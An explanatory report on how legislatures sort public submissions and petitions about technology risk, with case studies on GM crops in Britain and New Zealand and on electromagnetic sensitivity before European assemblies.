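# How legislatures sort credible from noncredible public input on technology risk

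## How public input reaches legislatures and how it is sorted

Public input on technology risk is what people outside government tell lawmakers about the harms a new technology might cause, through petitions, letters, written statements and testimony at hearings. Lawmakers ask for it partly because people who live with a technology sometimes notice trouble before officials do. Some of it contains credible claims, which are factual claims with enough evidence that competent specialists would think them worth checking, whether or not they prove right. Some contains fringe claims, which fall outside, and usually contradict, the working consensus of the relevant specialists. A large part contains no factual claims and only expresses what the sender wants.

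In triage, the next step, staff and members decide what to admit, read closely, answer or set aside. Fujiwara, Halligan and McKee, who work at the upper house of the New South Wales parliament, report in *Going viral* (2024) that it received about 1,600 submissions a year between 2004 and 2019 and has averaged 7,605 a year since. A submission is a written statement sent to a committee, regulator or department that has asked for views or evidence. Three or four staff usually run an inquiry. People disagree about whether false or copied input discredits the sound warnings that arrive with it. They also disagree about how to filter input without capture, in which a decision process comes to serve an organised interest, whether an industry or a campaign, instead of the public.

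### The channels

Petitions are the oldest channel. In the nineteenth century Parliament was the main recipient of public petitions in Britain, according to the Hansard Society's *Petitioning and people power*, but by 1974 the House of Commons committee on petitions had so little business that the House abolished it. The web revived the practice, and in 2011 the government opened a petitions site and promised debates for petitions with 100,000 signatures. In 2012 it added written replies for those with 10,000, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. A Petitions Committee of eleven MPs has overseen the present site since July 2015.

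According to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, any British citizen or UK resident may start a petition and must find five supporters before staff check it. Once staff publish it, each person may sign once. At 10,000 signatures the government replies. At 100,000 the Petitions Committee considers the petition for a debate, and MPs almost always hold one unless they have debated the subject recently or are about to. The pace can be uneven. According to the data UK Government and Parliament publish on each petition, a request for free transcripts of court hearings was submitted on 5 January 2026 and had five supporters within eleven minutes. Staff took a month to check and open it. It then passed 10,000 signatures on the morning of 10 February and 100,000 that evening. The Ministry of Justice declined the request on 3 March, and MPs debated it on 23 March.

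In a call for submissions, a committee chooses a subject, writes terms of reference stating what its inquiry may examine, and invites people to write in. Anyone, expert or not, may send a submission, usually called written evidence, to a House of Commons committee under the House's *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022). The committee then questions witnesses at hearings and usually publishes a report, which the government should answer within two months. Many witnesses have already sent in a submission, but a committee may also invite people to fill gaps in what it has received.

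Letters to individual members are the least visible channel, because each member's office handles its own mail and outsiders seldom learn how much arrived or what it contained. Commons committees do not normally investigate personal complaints and refer complainants to their constituency MP, so a person who believes that a phone mast is making them ill may well write to their MP first.

Government departments and agencies also collect public input. Before a government introduces a bill, the responsible department often publishes a proposal and consults on it, and legislators then learn what the public thought largely through the department's summary. After a bill becomes law, the legislature may leave the details to an agency. In the United States, the agency generally has to publish its proposal, take comments and answer the significant ones, a process called notice-and-comment. Courts enforce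 the duty to answer, which legislative committees do not have toward the people who write to them.

### Triage step by step

Most written rules concern the first step, admission. In 2025 the Australian Senate set up the *Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy* to study false and misleading information on those subjects. The committee's page gives four purposes for processing submissions: to keep senders' personal details private, to secure them the protection of parliamentary privilege, to give anyone criticised a right of reply, and to admit only material within the terms of reference. None of these purposes concerns accuracy, although the inquiry was about misinformation. From 7 October 2025 the committee also refused late submissions unless the sender already had an extension.

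Committee staff look carefully for defamation and private information in submissions, mostly because of privilege, the immunity that lets people speak to a parliament without fear of a lawsuit. When a committee accepts a submission, this protection extends to its contents. Under the Australian Senate's *How to make a submission to a Senate Committee Inquiry*, a committee may reject an irrelevant submission, and its contents then lose the protection. Commons committees need not accept a submission either, and need not publish one they accept, for instance if it is very long, needlessly offensive or defamatory.

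An inquiry's scope can sort a great deal of public input before anyone reads it. The Australian Parliament's *Inquiry into 5G in Australia* invited submissions in 2019 on the "deployment, adoption and application" of the network. This wording doesn't mention health or clearly exclude it, so the committee had to decide how relevant a letter about radiation was.

UK Parliament staff reject petitions on some twenty grounds, including asking for no clear action, concerning a matter outside the control of the government or the Commons, accusing an identifiable person of wrongdoing, and containing "false or unproven statements". Parliament's *What if a constituent's e-petition has been rejected?*, a page of advice for MPs, puts the share of rejected petitions at around three quarters. An unofficial tracker, repetition.me's *Petition Statistics*, had counted 107,799 rejected petitions and 66,311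 open or closed ones by 18 January 2025, a rejection rate of 62%. The two figures probably cover different periods. In both sources, the most common reason for rejection is duplication, and supporters of a duplicate can sign the existing petition instead. Neither source records how many petitions are rejected for false or unproven statements, the ground that matters most for technology risk.

Raw petition totals are misleading. *E Petitions are supposed to be a way to raise alarm* compared the serial numbers of petitions made 106 days apart in 2025, found a gap of 43,225, and concluded that officials were suppressing about 408 petitions a day. Staff replied that the serial numbers include petitions that never found five supporters and so were never checked.

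Committees next check who sent the submission. In Australia's lower house, a sender must give a full name and enough information for the committee to make contact, according to Parliament of Australia's *Documentary evidence*. Commons committees may publish a submission without its author's name, or keep it confidential, but they expect to know who wrote it. These checks are light. In New South Wales, staff email each author an acknowledgement and ask how the author wants the text published, which mainly establishes that the address works.

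Staff then group duplicates, many of which are campaign letters that an organiser writes and many real people send, with or without changes. By January 2025, the New Zealand parliament had received about 300,000 submissions on a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. Template letters count towards the total but add no new ideas to the debate, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). When a campaign gathered its supporters into one document, however, the clerks counted it as a single submission regardless of the number of names. The Spinoff reported that the largest of these, from the ACT party, had 31,022 supporters. The same number of people could therefore count as one submission or as tens of thousands, depending on how an organiser collected their support.

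Software can help staff find copied text. Clerks at Westminster use an AI tool that lists earlier texts at least 80% similar to a new one, and staff make the decision, according to an answer in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). The tool covers questions that MPs table, not letters from the public, but the same method would work on letters. A campaign could avoid detection by having a language model reword every letter, since each copy could then fall below the threshold while making the same argument.

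The remaining submissions are coded by theme so that a committee can use them. A reader tags each submission, or each passage, by subject and position. The choice of tags matters, because a letter about a mast beside a school might count under health, planning or property values. Coding also becomes impractical when there are too many responses to read. In 2021, a New South Wales committee examining a bill on assisted dying received 39,915 responses to an online questionnaire. Staff could not read all the free-text answers and published a subsample from different viewpoints. Fujiwara and colleagues were wary of using AI for this work, and cited a trial for the Australian corporate regulator in which a model's summaries of submissions missed context and created extra checking. The trial dates from the first half of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

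The rules describe weighting less than any other step. Another New South Wales inquiry, into birth trauma, received more than 4,000 submissions in 2023. Staff dealt first with organisations, then with individuals living in the state, and put texts of over 500 words ahead of shorter ones, which they processed in bulk. They kept submissions by individuals from outside the state confidential. Each of these practices is a defensible way to find substance quickly, but each favours some submitters. Putting organisations first helps those that already have staff to write for them, and length has become a poor sign of effort now that a language model can turn a sentence into three pages.

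An earlier committee in the same house sampled its submissions instead. In 2019 it had fourteen days to report on a bill to decriminalise abortion and received over 13,000 submissions. Staff read every fiftieth text from the web portal, then every twenty-fifth, and published a hundred of them with the names removed. Of these, 96 opposed the bill, which Parliament passed the following month. Sampling like this takes little work and gives a fair picture of the people who wrote in, but it could easily miss a single submission that contained an important fact.

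Committees also choose which people to hear in person. Pearse (2025) reported in *Justice committee unable to hear all oral submissions on Treaty Principles Bill* that the New Zealand committee could hear only a "small proportion" of those who asked to speak. The New South Wales committee on assisted dying had 16 days between the closing date and its first hearing. That was not enough time to find witnesses among more than 3,000 submissions, so members for and against the bill nominated their own. In the birth trauma inquiry, staff asked advocacy groups to suggest people who could cope with giving evidence, which protected vulnerable witnesses and also gave organised groups a say in who appeared.

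Replies are the last stage, and petitions do comparatively well at getting them. By April 2026, UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions* listed 282 with a government response, 52 that MPs had debated, and one that had gone without a debate. The response does not always address the request. When the government answered a petition to bar people with terrorism convictions from public office, the Petitions Committee asked for a more direct response, and the department issued a revised one in May 2026. Committees rarely answer submissions individually. Senders can expect an acknowledgement and a place on the record, though the latter is not automatic. The New Zealand committee sent the treaty bill back to the House early, with many submissions unconsidered, and Parliament agreed to add them all to the record only after about a week of political fighting, according to RNZ's *The parliamentary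 processes behind the missing submissions story* (2025).

### Four questions that need separate answers

People arguing about "fake" or "bad" public input often conflate four questions: whether the sender is real, whether the text is the sender's own, whether the senders resemble the public, and whether the factual claims are sound. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a letter can summarize the research accurately even if the name on it is forged, and a sincere person can write an original letter that is entirely wrong.

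Legislatures can check that a sender exists from the contact details and sometimes by calling or emailing. Authorship is harder to check. The UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* requires a contribution to be original, but it allows others to help write it if the sender can confirm that the text truly represents their views. By that standard, help from a friend or a chatbot is acceptable. A campaign letter may fail the originality requirement and still express what its sender thinks. Astroturfing, which is organised or paid input made to look like spontaneous public opinion, differs because it deceives the reader about who is speaking or why.

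Submissions cannot establish what the public as a whole thinks, because people who choose to respond differ from those who do not. Collecting more submissions or screening them does not remove this bias, known as self-selection. Some members of the assisted dying committee objected that the questionnaire's totals did not reflect the community, and the staff paper accepts that such totals represent only those who chose to respond. Petitions also count only support, not opposition. One petitioner asked the UK Government and Parliament for an "oppose" vote so that small, well-organised campaigns would not be mistaken for general opinion, but staff rejected the petition as unclear. To learn what the public thinks, a legislature needs a survey of a random sample.

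Whether a claim is sound depends on measurements, studies and people able to judge them, not on how many people make it. A petition with 200,000 signatures against a phone mast shows legislators that many people object to it, but not how it affects the body. They might learn more from one engineer with a certified meter reading that shows a fault.

Petitions and evidence call for different tests. A petition expresses a preference, which cannot be false, so the proper checks are whether each signature belongs to a distinct, eligible person and whether the request lies within the legislature's power. Evidence makes a claim of fact and should be judged on whether it is true or at least well supported, however many people repeat it. Submissions often mix the two. For example, "ban masts near schools, because they cause cancer" contains a demand that anyone may make and a factual claim that specialists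 can examine.

The British rules nearly reverse these tests. Petition staff must reject any text with false or unproven statements, and outsiders cannot review their judgement because staff do not publish the texts they reject. The Commons requires honesty in submissions and treats deliberate deception as a contempt, but its guidance describes no routine check of whether a sincere claim is correct. The petition rule against unproven statements is a particular problem for new technologies, because early warnings are nearly always unproven at first. Petitioners can get round the rule by dropping the factual claim and keeping the demand, but then MPs do not see the reasons for the demand.

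### The disputed technologies

Genetically modified crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, often by inserting a gene from another species. Farmers have grown them commercially on a large scale since the mid-1990s, mostly maize, soybeans and cotton that tolerate a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Newer gene editing can change a plant's DNA without leaving foreign genes in it, and governments disagree over whether the same rules should apply. Opponents worry about food safety, the spread of genes to wild plants and neighbouring fields, and the control seed companies gain over farmers. Scientific bodies have generally found the approved crops as safe to eat as conventional ones, but that finding has little bearing on who controls the seed.

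Radiofrequency fields are the radio waves that phones, masts and Wi-Fi use. They can heat tissue, as a microwave oven does at far higher power, but unlike X-rays they do not break chemical bonds. Exposure limits are based on this heating. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body based in Germany, starts from a whole-body absorption of about 4 watts per kilogram, which is enough to raise core temperature by roughly 1°C. It divides this by 50 to set a limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram for the general public, and sets separate limits for parts of the body such as the head. Many governments adopt these values. Australia's radiation protection agency closely follows them in its national standard, and the US Federal Communications Commission applies its own limits, which it adopted in 1996 on similar reasoning.

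Critics argue that long exposure to weaker fields does harm without heating, and that the limits are therefore based on the wrong effect. ICNIRP says such harm has not been established. The dispute has some basis in official science. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for limited evidence, mainly because of studies of heavy mobile phone users. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, uses the same kind of waves, in some places at higher frequencies that penetrate less deeply into the body.

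Electromagnetic sensitivity refers to symptoms that sufferers attribute to electromagnetic fields far below these limits. They report headaches, exhaustion, poor sleep, tingling skin and trouble concentrating, and some leave jobs or homes to escape the source. The symptoms are real, but their cause is disputed. Researchers test whether the fields are responsible through provocation studies, which expose volunteers to a real or sham field without telling them which, and record whether they detect it and how they feel. A letter from a sufferer therefore combines first-hand testimony about an illness, which a committee has little reason to doubt, with a claim about its cause that the sufferer's experience alone cannot settle.

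## Genetically modified crops: Britain in 2003 and New Zealand in 2025

Britain and New Zealand each asked the public about genetically modified (GM) crops before deciding whether farmers could grow them, and in both countries most people who replied were opposed. The British government commissioned and paid for a public debate in 2003, which a House of Commons committee then reviewed. In New Zealand, a parliamentary committee made an ordinary call for submissions on a bill in 2025. The British case is better for measuring self-selection because academics surveyed a cross-section of the population within weeks of the debate.

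### Britain's "GM Nation?"

At the end of the 1990s, biotechnology companies in Britain agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists grew weedkiller-tolerant maize, beet and oilseed rape on working farms to measure how the weedkillers used with these crops affected farmland wildlife. Before deciding what to do next, ministers sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". They also commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits, but both came out in July 2003, too late for most people in the debate to use them.

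An academic lawyer, Malcolm Grant, chaired the steering board, whose members included supporters of GM crops, opponents and people with no fixed view. The debate had a budget of £500,000 (New Statesman, 2003). It ran for six weeks in June and July and opened with six regional events, which drew a little over 1,000 people. Local groups then held their own meetings, with estimates of the number ranging from 400 to 700 in the Open University's teaching material on the debate. *New Scientist* put attendance at 8,000 or more, in a report that the campaign site GMWatch reprinted in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*. The organisers supplied a booklet, a videotape that most groups ignored, and a feedback form that people could also complete online. They received about 37,000 completed forms.

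Because anyone could attend a meeting or return a form, the organisers recruited ten closed discussion groups as a check. They called these groups "narrow but deep" and excluded people who already knew a lot about the GM controversy or had taken part in it. Each group met at the beginning and end of the consultation, so the organisers could see whether ordinary people changed their minds as they learned more.

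Of the people who returned a form, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2% would accept them in any circumstances. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) reprints the BBC's report of the result and part of the official analysis of the forms. Greenpeace wrote in *The politics of GM in the UK* (2003) that 86% of participants firmly opposed growing the crops. That figure probably comes from a different question on the form, about eating GM food. Either way, it describes people who chose to fill in a form.

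The closed groups began less hostile and less certain. Over the two meetings, their members grew more worried about the risks but also more willing to see possible uses in medicine and in poor countries. The steering board concluded that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). Among the people who returned forms, the link could easily run the other way, since those who already disliked GM crops had the most reason to read about them. The groups are better evidence because the same people answered twice, but they had fewer than a hundred members altogether, which is enough to suggest a direction of change but far too few to produce a percentage comparable with a national survey's.

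The academics who evaluated the debate commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed a representative quota sample of 1,363 people aged 15 and over, face to face, between 19 July and 12 September 2003. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it.

The forms and the survey asked different questions, so the gap between their percentages does not measure bias, but it is still too wide to be explained by wording. The most telling difference is the 39% who were neither for nor against GM food. They were the largest group in the country but were almost missing from the debate's results. People with no view for or against have little reason to find a form, complete it and send it back.

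The survey was less favourable to GM crops than FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) might suggest. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. Among those interviewed, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Many of them also saw possible benefits, with 56% expecting some for developing countries and 45% for consumers. So the forms correctly showed the direction of public opinion but greatly overstated its strength. The comparison doesn't show whether the people who returned forms were sincere, or whether they were right about health or wildlife.

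The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented the GM companies in Britain, made a stronger charge, that campaigners had manufactured the result. It said that cluster analysis identified nearly 80% of the forms as the work of campaign groups. Grant rejected this, as McCarthy reported at the time. Cluster analysis sorts forms into groups with similar answers. On a form made up mostly of set questions, people who strongly dislike GM crops will tick much the same boxes whether or not anyone tells them to, so similar answers are weak evidence of organisation. Batches of forms from one address, or identical written comments, would be much better evidence.

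On 17 July, just before the debate closed, the environment minister told the Commons that more than 17,000 forms had arrived so far, according to Hansard (2003). The final total was more than double that. The jump may reflect a last push by campaigners, but it could also reflect ordinary people waiting until the deadline or officials working through a backlog of post.

In November 2003 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, which oversees the environment department, reported on the debate. It credited the organisers with trying something new but called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to the publisher's summary of its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate*. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that the members blamed the government for providing too little money and setting too tight a deadline. The evaluation reached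 a similar view and put more weight on the debate's design. More money and time would probably have brought in more people without correcting for self-selection.

Many participants also complained that the decision had already been made. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that people suspected the debate was "only a camouflage". In June, before the debate was over, New Statesman had argued that the body doing the consulting must be willing to accept an unwelcome answer, and that decision-makers need a formal procedure for responding to the public's advice and explaining why they do not follow it. The "GM Nation?" debate had no such procedure, so ministers could take what they liked from it.

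Their decisions followed the farm trials more closely than the forms. In the trials, the weedkillers used with GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional spraying, while those used with GM maize left more. On 5 March 2004 a second Commons committee, on environmental audit, unanimously advised against using these trials as grounds for approving the maize. GMWatch's *Responses to the Environmental Audit Committee report* (2004) recounts that a minister rejected the committee's call for more testing. On 9 March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told the Commons that the government agreed in principle to commercial growing of the GM maize and opposed growing the beet and oilseed rape.

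Beckett attached conditions to growing the maize. Growers would have to manage it as the farmers in the trials had done and keep it apart from other crops. The GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate neighbours whose harvest the maize contaminated. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it at the end of the month and said the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers planted no commercial GM crop in the years that followed.

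The majority of people who returned forms therefore indirectly got the outcome they wanted. The government did not accept their demand for a ban, but it did accept a worry that many of them shared with less hostile people, about crops mixing and who would pay. About 18% of those returning forms had said they could accept GM crops only if there was no risk of cross-contamination. A minister could write that condition into a rule, which is perhaps why it had more effect than the demand for a ban from the 54%.

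### New Zealand's royal commission

New Zealand had already examined the same question through a Royal Commission on Genetic Modification, which the government appointed in 2000. The commission was an independent inquiry with four members, chaired by a former chief justice, Sir Thomas Eichelbaum. The public sent it more than 10,000 written submissions, most of them against genetic modification. It gave formal standing to about a hundred organisations, including research institutes, farming bodies, Māori groups, organic growers and Greenpeace, and heard them over thirteen weeks. These organisations could bring expert witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The commissioners also travelled to public meetings and hui (Māori gatherings), and commissioned an opinion survey.

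In 2001 New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification rejected both a GM-free country and unrestricted use, and advised proceeding with caution. Opponents lost on their main demand, as they would before a parliamentary committee in 2025. But in 2001 they had presented their best witnesses and questioned the industry's, and the commissioners had explained why they disagreed with them. The government kept applications to release GM organisms on hold until October 2003. During that time Parliament added civil liability rules to the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act, which governs such releases.

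### The Gene Technology Bill before the Health Committee

Under that law genetic modification is legal, but researchers have in practice had to keep it inside laboratories. After the 2023 election the National Party, the largest in the new coalition, promised both its partners, ACT and New Zealand First, that it would loosen the rules. The resulting Gene Technology Bill passed its first reading on 17 December 2024, and the House sent it to the Health Committee. The committee took submissions until 17 February 2025, according to the law firm Buddle Findlay's *Gene Technology Bill is referred to Health Select Committee*. That gave the public two months, including Christmas and most of New Zealand's summer holidays. The organic farming association Soil & Health asked for at least six months more.

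The bill would set up a Gene Technology Regulator inside the Environmental Protection Authority and sort activities by risk. Activities of medium, high or uncertain risk would need a licence. Researchers and companies would have to notify the regulator of low-risk ones. Below these would be "non-notifiable" activities, which would have to follow rules but need not be reported, and then "exempt" ones, which the law would not regulate.

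The argument over the bill was largely about the exempt tier. Gene editing cuts DNA at a chosen place. In unguided repair, the cell mends the cut by itself, often leaving a small random change. In guided repair, the scientist supplies a short DNA template so that the cell mends the cut in a predicted way. The bill would exempt unguided repair, and probably guided repair, in plants, animals and microorganisms. Supporters pointed out that such changes put no foreign gene into the organism and could often have arisen through ordinary breeding. Critics objected that nobody would know where the organisms were.

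#### How many submissions there were

The published totals differ mainly because people counted at different stages. In early 2025 the committee said, in a statement carried in Scoop's *Gene Technology Bill*, that it had received "just under 15,000" submissions, which staff still had to check for duplicates and against the criteria for acceptance. *Majority of Submitters Opposed the Gene Technology Bill* (2025), a release by GE-Free NZ, which campaigns against genetic engineering, put the number received at 14,947. After the committee reported in October, GE-Free NZ put the number considered at 14,745. News reports of "15,000 people" round up the number received and treat each submission as a separate person.

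If both of the campaign's figures are right, the checks removed 202 submissions, a little over 1%. That is a small share for a bill that attracted letters with shared wording, so the committee probably removed repeat entries and texts that broke its rules, but kept identical letters signed by different people.

GE-Free NZ counted 14,321 of the 14,745 submissions (97.1%) as opposed to the bill. The group had an obvious interest in the number, but *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (Steele, 2026), an independent report, also says that most submissions opposed the bill. By GE-Free NZ's count, a further 1.4% recommended changes.

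Both sides had organised, with opponents trying to raise the number of submissions and the industry trying to keep it down. The Māori health organisation Hāpai Te Hauora, for example, used its website to urge people to write in against the bill (RNZ, 2025). BioTechNZ (2025), a trade body with more than 100 member companies, told the committee that it had worked with other industry bodies and research institutes and would not repeat their points, out of respect for the committee's reading time. The dairy farmers' body DairyNZ offered to appear jointly with others that held similar views.

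One industry submission could thus represent a hundred firms, while a hundred opponents who each posted a letter counted as a hundred submissions. This difference in tactics, as well as self-selection, limits the 97% figure as a measure of public feeling. But dismissing the figure would overlook that the industry's restraint was also a strategy, one that suits a committee short of time.

#### Who got to speak

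Around 900 submitters asked to address the committee. It planned to hear more than 400 of them in 45 hours, or less than seven minutes each, including questions. To fit them in, members agreed to split into two subcommittees on three of the five days first announced.

The committee said it would hear people who had made a "substantive" submission, which it described as one that recommended improvements to the bill, was unique rather than part of a form letter, and ran to more than a few sentences. The announcement left unclear whether a submission had to pass all three tests, none of which concerned accuracy. The uniqueness and length tests are reasonable ways to avoid spending hearing time on copies. The requirement to recommend improvements could easily have worked against outright opponents, because somebody who wants Parliament to drop a bill may have no improvement to suggest.

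GE-Free NZ objected to the number of speakers and the time they had. In a release on Scoop, its president, Claire Bleakley, wondered whether the government was in a hurry because it was finalising biotechnology deals with the United States. The committee's own figures support the complaint about time, which doesn't depend on her speculation. The group also said that most speakers supported the bill on the first day, when the full committee sat together. It recorded the last hearing as 2 April.

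The committee heard roughly four times as many submitters as the royal commission in a small fraction of the time, and the format did not let one side question the other's experts. In its *GE Free NZ submission to Gene Technology Bill 2025* (2025), GE-Free NZ had asked for extra time to bring expert witnesses. A committee hearing is well suited to learning what many people object to, but with seven minutes a speaker, members can hardly find out which of two scientists is right.

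#### What the detailed submissions objected to

Several of the longer submissions came from bodies that did not object to gene technology itself. The New Zealand Law Society's *Gene Technology Bill* questioned the regulator's independence, the limited rights of appeal, the narrow scope for reviewing the regulator's decisions, and the minister's broad power to make regulations. These are questions of administrative law that a lawyer would raise about a bill on any subject.

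In its *Submission on Gene Technology Bill*, AgResearch, a state research institute that develops GM grasses, raised the effects of one industry on another. It asked, for example, whether an organically grown apple would fail the organic industry's standards if pollen from a GM pine landed on it, and urged the government to align the rules and the standards before the law passed. It thought that the courts could deal with liability, but that many claims were avoidable. Soil & Health, on the other side of the debate, objected that the bill lacked adequate liability provisions.

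The most useful reading of the submissions came from Simon Upton, who was not on the committee. He is the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an officer of Parliament who is independent of the government. In February he had made a submission that supported the bill in general terms but asked for changes. Some MPs later asked him how they could make the bill more trustworthy, and he replied in September with *Options to strengthen gene technology risk management* (2025).

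Upton compared the bill with the law elsewhere. Australia exempts only unguided repair, and does not allow exempt organisms into the environment. The United States and England exempt plants and animals but not microorganisms, and the European Union was proposing to exempt only plants. The American rules limit an exempt plant to 12 edits and the European proposal to 20, whereas the New Zealand bill had no limit. The bill therefore went further than "catching up" with other countries.

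Upton also showed that objections overlapped across the two camps. Fonterra, the country's largest dairy exporter, had worried that exempt organisms would be hard to trace, as had DairyNZ, Horticulture New Zealand, the meat body Beef + Lamb New Zealand, Federated Farmers and the organic producers. Exporters need to tell foreign buyers what is in a shipment, and the organic sector needs to know what is growing on neighbouring land. He proposed that anyone releasing an organism should at least have to register it. He would also have removed the minister's power to give the regulator general policy directions, opened the review process to anyone whose interest in a decision was greater than the general public's, and added civil liability rules like those in the existing Act.

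It took one expert office, with time to read a few long submissions, to find an objection shared by organisations from organic growers to Fonterra. The percentages for and against would not have shown it, because some of these organisations backed the reform and others wanted it withdrawn.

#### What the committee changed

The committee's deadline was extended twice while the coalition parties argued. In August, Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, said his party had attached "caveats and codicils" from the start, according to RNZ (2025). The committee reported on 10 October 2025 and recommended that the bill proceed with amendments.

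The proposed amendments to New Zealand's gene technology bill would make the regulator more independent and its work more transparent, as The Spinoff's *Divided over DNA* explains. They put the list of exempt organisms and technologies in a schedule of the bill. The original bill protected kaitiaki relationships, the guardianship Māori have over particular species, only for indigenous ones. The amended text, in New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill*, adds species believed to have been brought by canoe from elsewhere in the Pacific before 1769.

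The objections on trade, liability and review fared less well. The table sets them beside the one on independence.

| Objection | Who raised it | Position in the October 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| The minister has too much influence over the regulator | New Zealand Law Society; Upton | The committee recommended more independence |
| Releases could harm exports, and nobody could trace them | Fonterra; DairyNZ; Horticulture New Zealand; GE-Free NZ; Upton | The purpose clause still covers only risks to people's health and safety and to the environment |
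| Neighbours have no clear claim for contamination | Soil & Health; AgResearch, which preferred to prevent disputes; Upton | The bill's outline lists offences and financial penalties for breaches, but no compensation scheme |
| Too few people can challenge a decision | New Zealand Law Society; Upton | A schedule still defines who may ask for a review |

The changes that got through probably did so because they left the core of the reform intact. The bill was meant to make the technology cheaper to use, and making growers liable for contamination or requiring them to register every release raises that cost. The status of the objectors does not explain which changes succeeded. Upton raised all four objections, and the committee clearly took up only one. A state research institute shared organic growers' worry about liability, and exporters with far more influence than any campaign group had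 asked for registration.

### Two readings of the 97%

GE-Free NZ argued that the committee had ignored the public. Bleakley called the report "a public disgrace" and said that the committee had listened to the 1.2% of submitters from the GM industry. OANZ, the organic sector's national body, said in its *Gene Tech Bill Update* that the committee had left out necessary environmental protections.

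The other reading is that submissions should not be treated as votes, because people who volunteer their views can differ greatly from the rest of the public, as the British survey shows. A committee that followed the majority of submissions would let whichever side was better at collecting letters decide the outcome. The Royal Commission also declined to follow the majority of its 10,000 submissions, and much of its authority came from explaining why.

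The second reading is right about the number, but the committee still needed to answer the arguments. The critics have a better case on those than the 97.1% figure suggests. Their objections about trade, tracing and liability are substantive and would deserve an answer even if only one person had raised them. The campaign made this easier to overlook by leading with a figure that the bill's supporters could easily dismiss. They would have found it harder to reply if the campaign had led with the fact that Fonterra and the organic growers had asked for much the same thing.

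The bill did not pass, and without New Zealand First's votes the government had no majority for it. OANZ (2025) praised the party for reflecting the concerns of thousands of people who had written in against releasing GM organisms. But New Zealand First said its opposition to releases had been clear in the coalition agreement it signed in 2023, more than a year before the committee invited submissions. The submissions may have stiffened the party's position, but they did not create it.

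In November 2025 Peters told a crowd of several hundred outside Parliament that the bill would not go ahead if it could not be fixed. ACT objected instead to the Māori Advisory Committee, which it wanted the government to remove. National held talks with Labour, whose spokesman, Reuben Davidson, complained that the bill combined widely supported uses, such as medical research, with much riskier outdoor ones. Upton had also suggested separating the two, because an organism that has spread in the wild is unlikely to be retrieved. In May 2026 Penny Simmonds, the third minister responsible for the bill, said that negotiations and policy changes resulting from the committee's work were still under way.

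They did not finish in time. The bill was still awaiting its second reading in April 2026, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026). In June, O'Neill's *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the bill would pass before the election. Parliament dissolved on 1 October, as Oliver's *Parliament adjourns, blows are traded and awards are awarded* (2026) had said it would, and unfinished bills lapse at a dissolution. More than 60 lapsed, by an RNZ count cited in News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026), and the Gene Technology Bill was almost certainly among them. The election on 7 November left the outgoing coalition short of a majority. On 27 November, when the final results came out, the caretaker prime minister, Christopher Luxon, said formal talks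 with the small Opportunity Party would begin, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

The new House can revive a lapsed bill by a simple resolution. The bill would then resume between the committee's report and the second reading, and the government would not have to consult the public again.

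## Electromagnetic sensitivity before European assemblies, 2011–2015

Campaigners who believe that phone masts and Wi-Fi make people ill have put their case to two European bodies. In 2011 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe largely accepted it. In 2015 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) rejected a draft that would have done the same. Neither body makes law. The Assembly, whose members came from the national parliaments of 47 countries at the time, adopts recommendations to governments. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. The EESC advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other organisations.

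### Resolution 1815

The Assembly's text began with a May 2009 motion in which Huss, Cortajarena Iturrioz and colleagues (2009) called on authorities, citizens and industry to discuss electromagnetic fields. The first signatory, Jean Huss of Luxembourg, then became rapporteur, so he investigated the alarm he had raised and drafted the text on it for the committee.

The environment committee heard experts in September 2010 and February 2011. *The potential dangers of electromagnetic fields and their effect on the environment* (Huss, 2011) summarises their evidence. An official from Luxembourg's health ministry described simple ways of reducing fields at home, which he said could end headaches and insomnia. Ulrich Warnke, from a bionics institute in Saarbrücken, suggested that artificial waves might be a major cause of whale strandings and the collapse of bee colonies. Mobile operators defended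 the existing limits, which the French campaign group Robin des Toits attacked. The European Environment Agency's representative argued for precaution, citing asbestos and tobacco. A cancer specialist said that tests on several hundred French patients confirmed a syndrome of intolerance to the fields.

This was a wide range of opinion, but Huss mentioned no witness who had run a provocation study and discussed no such study in his report. His main evidence for the condition came from the oncologist Dominique Belpomme, who had examined more than 200 people who described themselves as electrosensitive. Huss wrote that Belpomme's clinical and biological tests had proved the syndrome. Such tests can show that people are ill but not that a field made them ill, because everyone in the group had settled on that explanation before the tests began.

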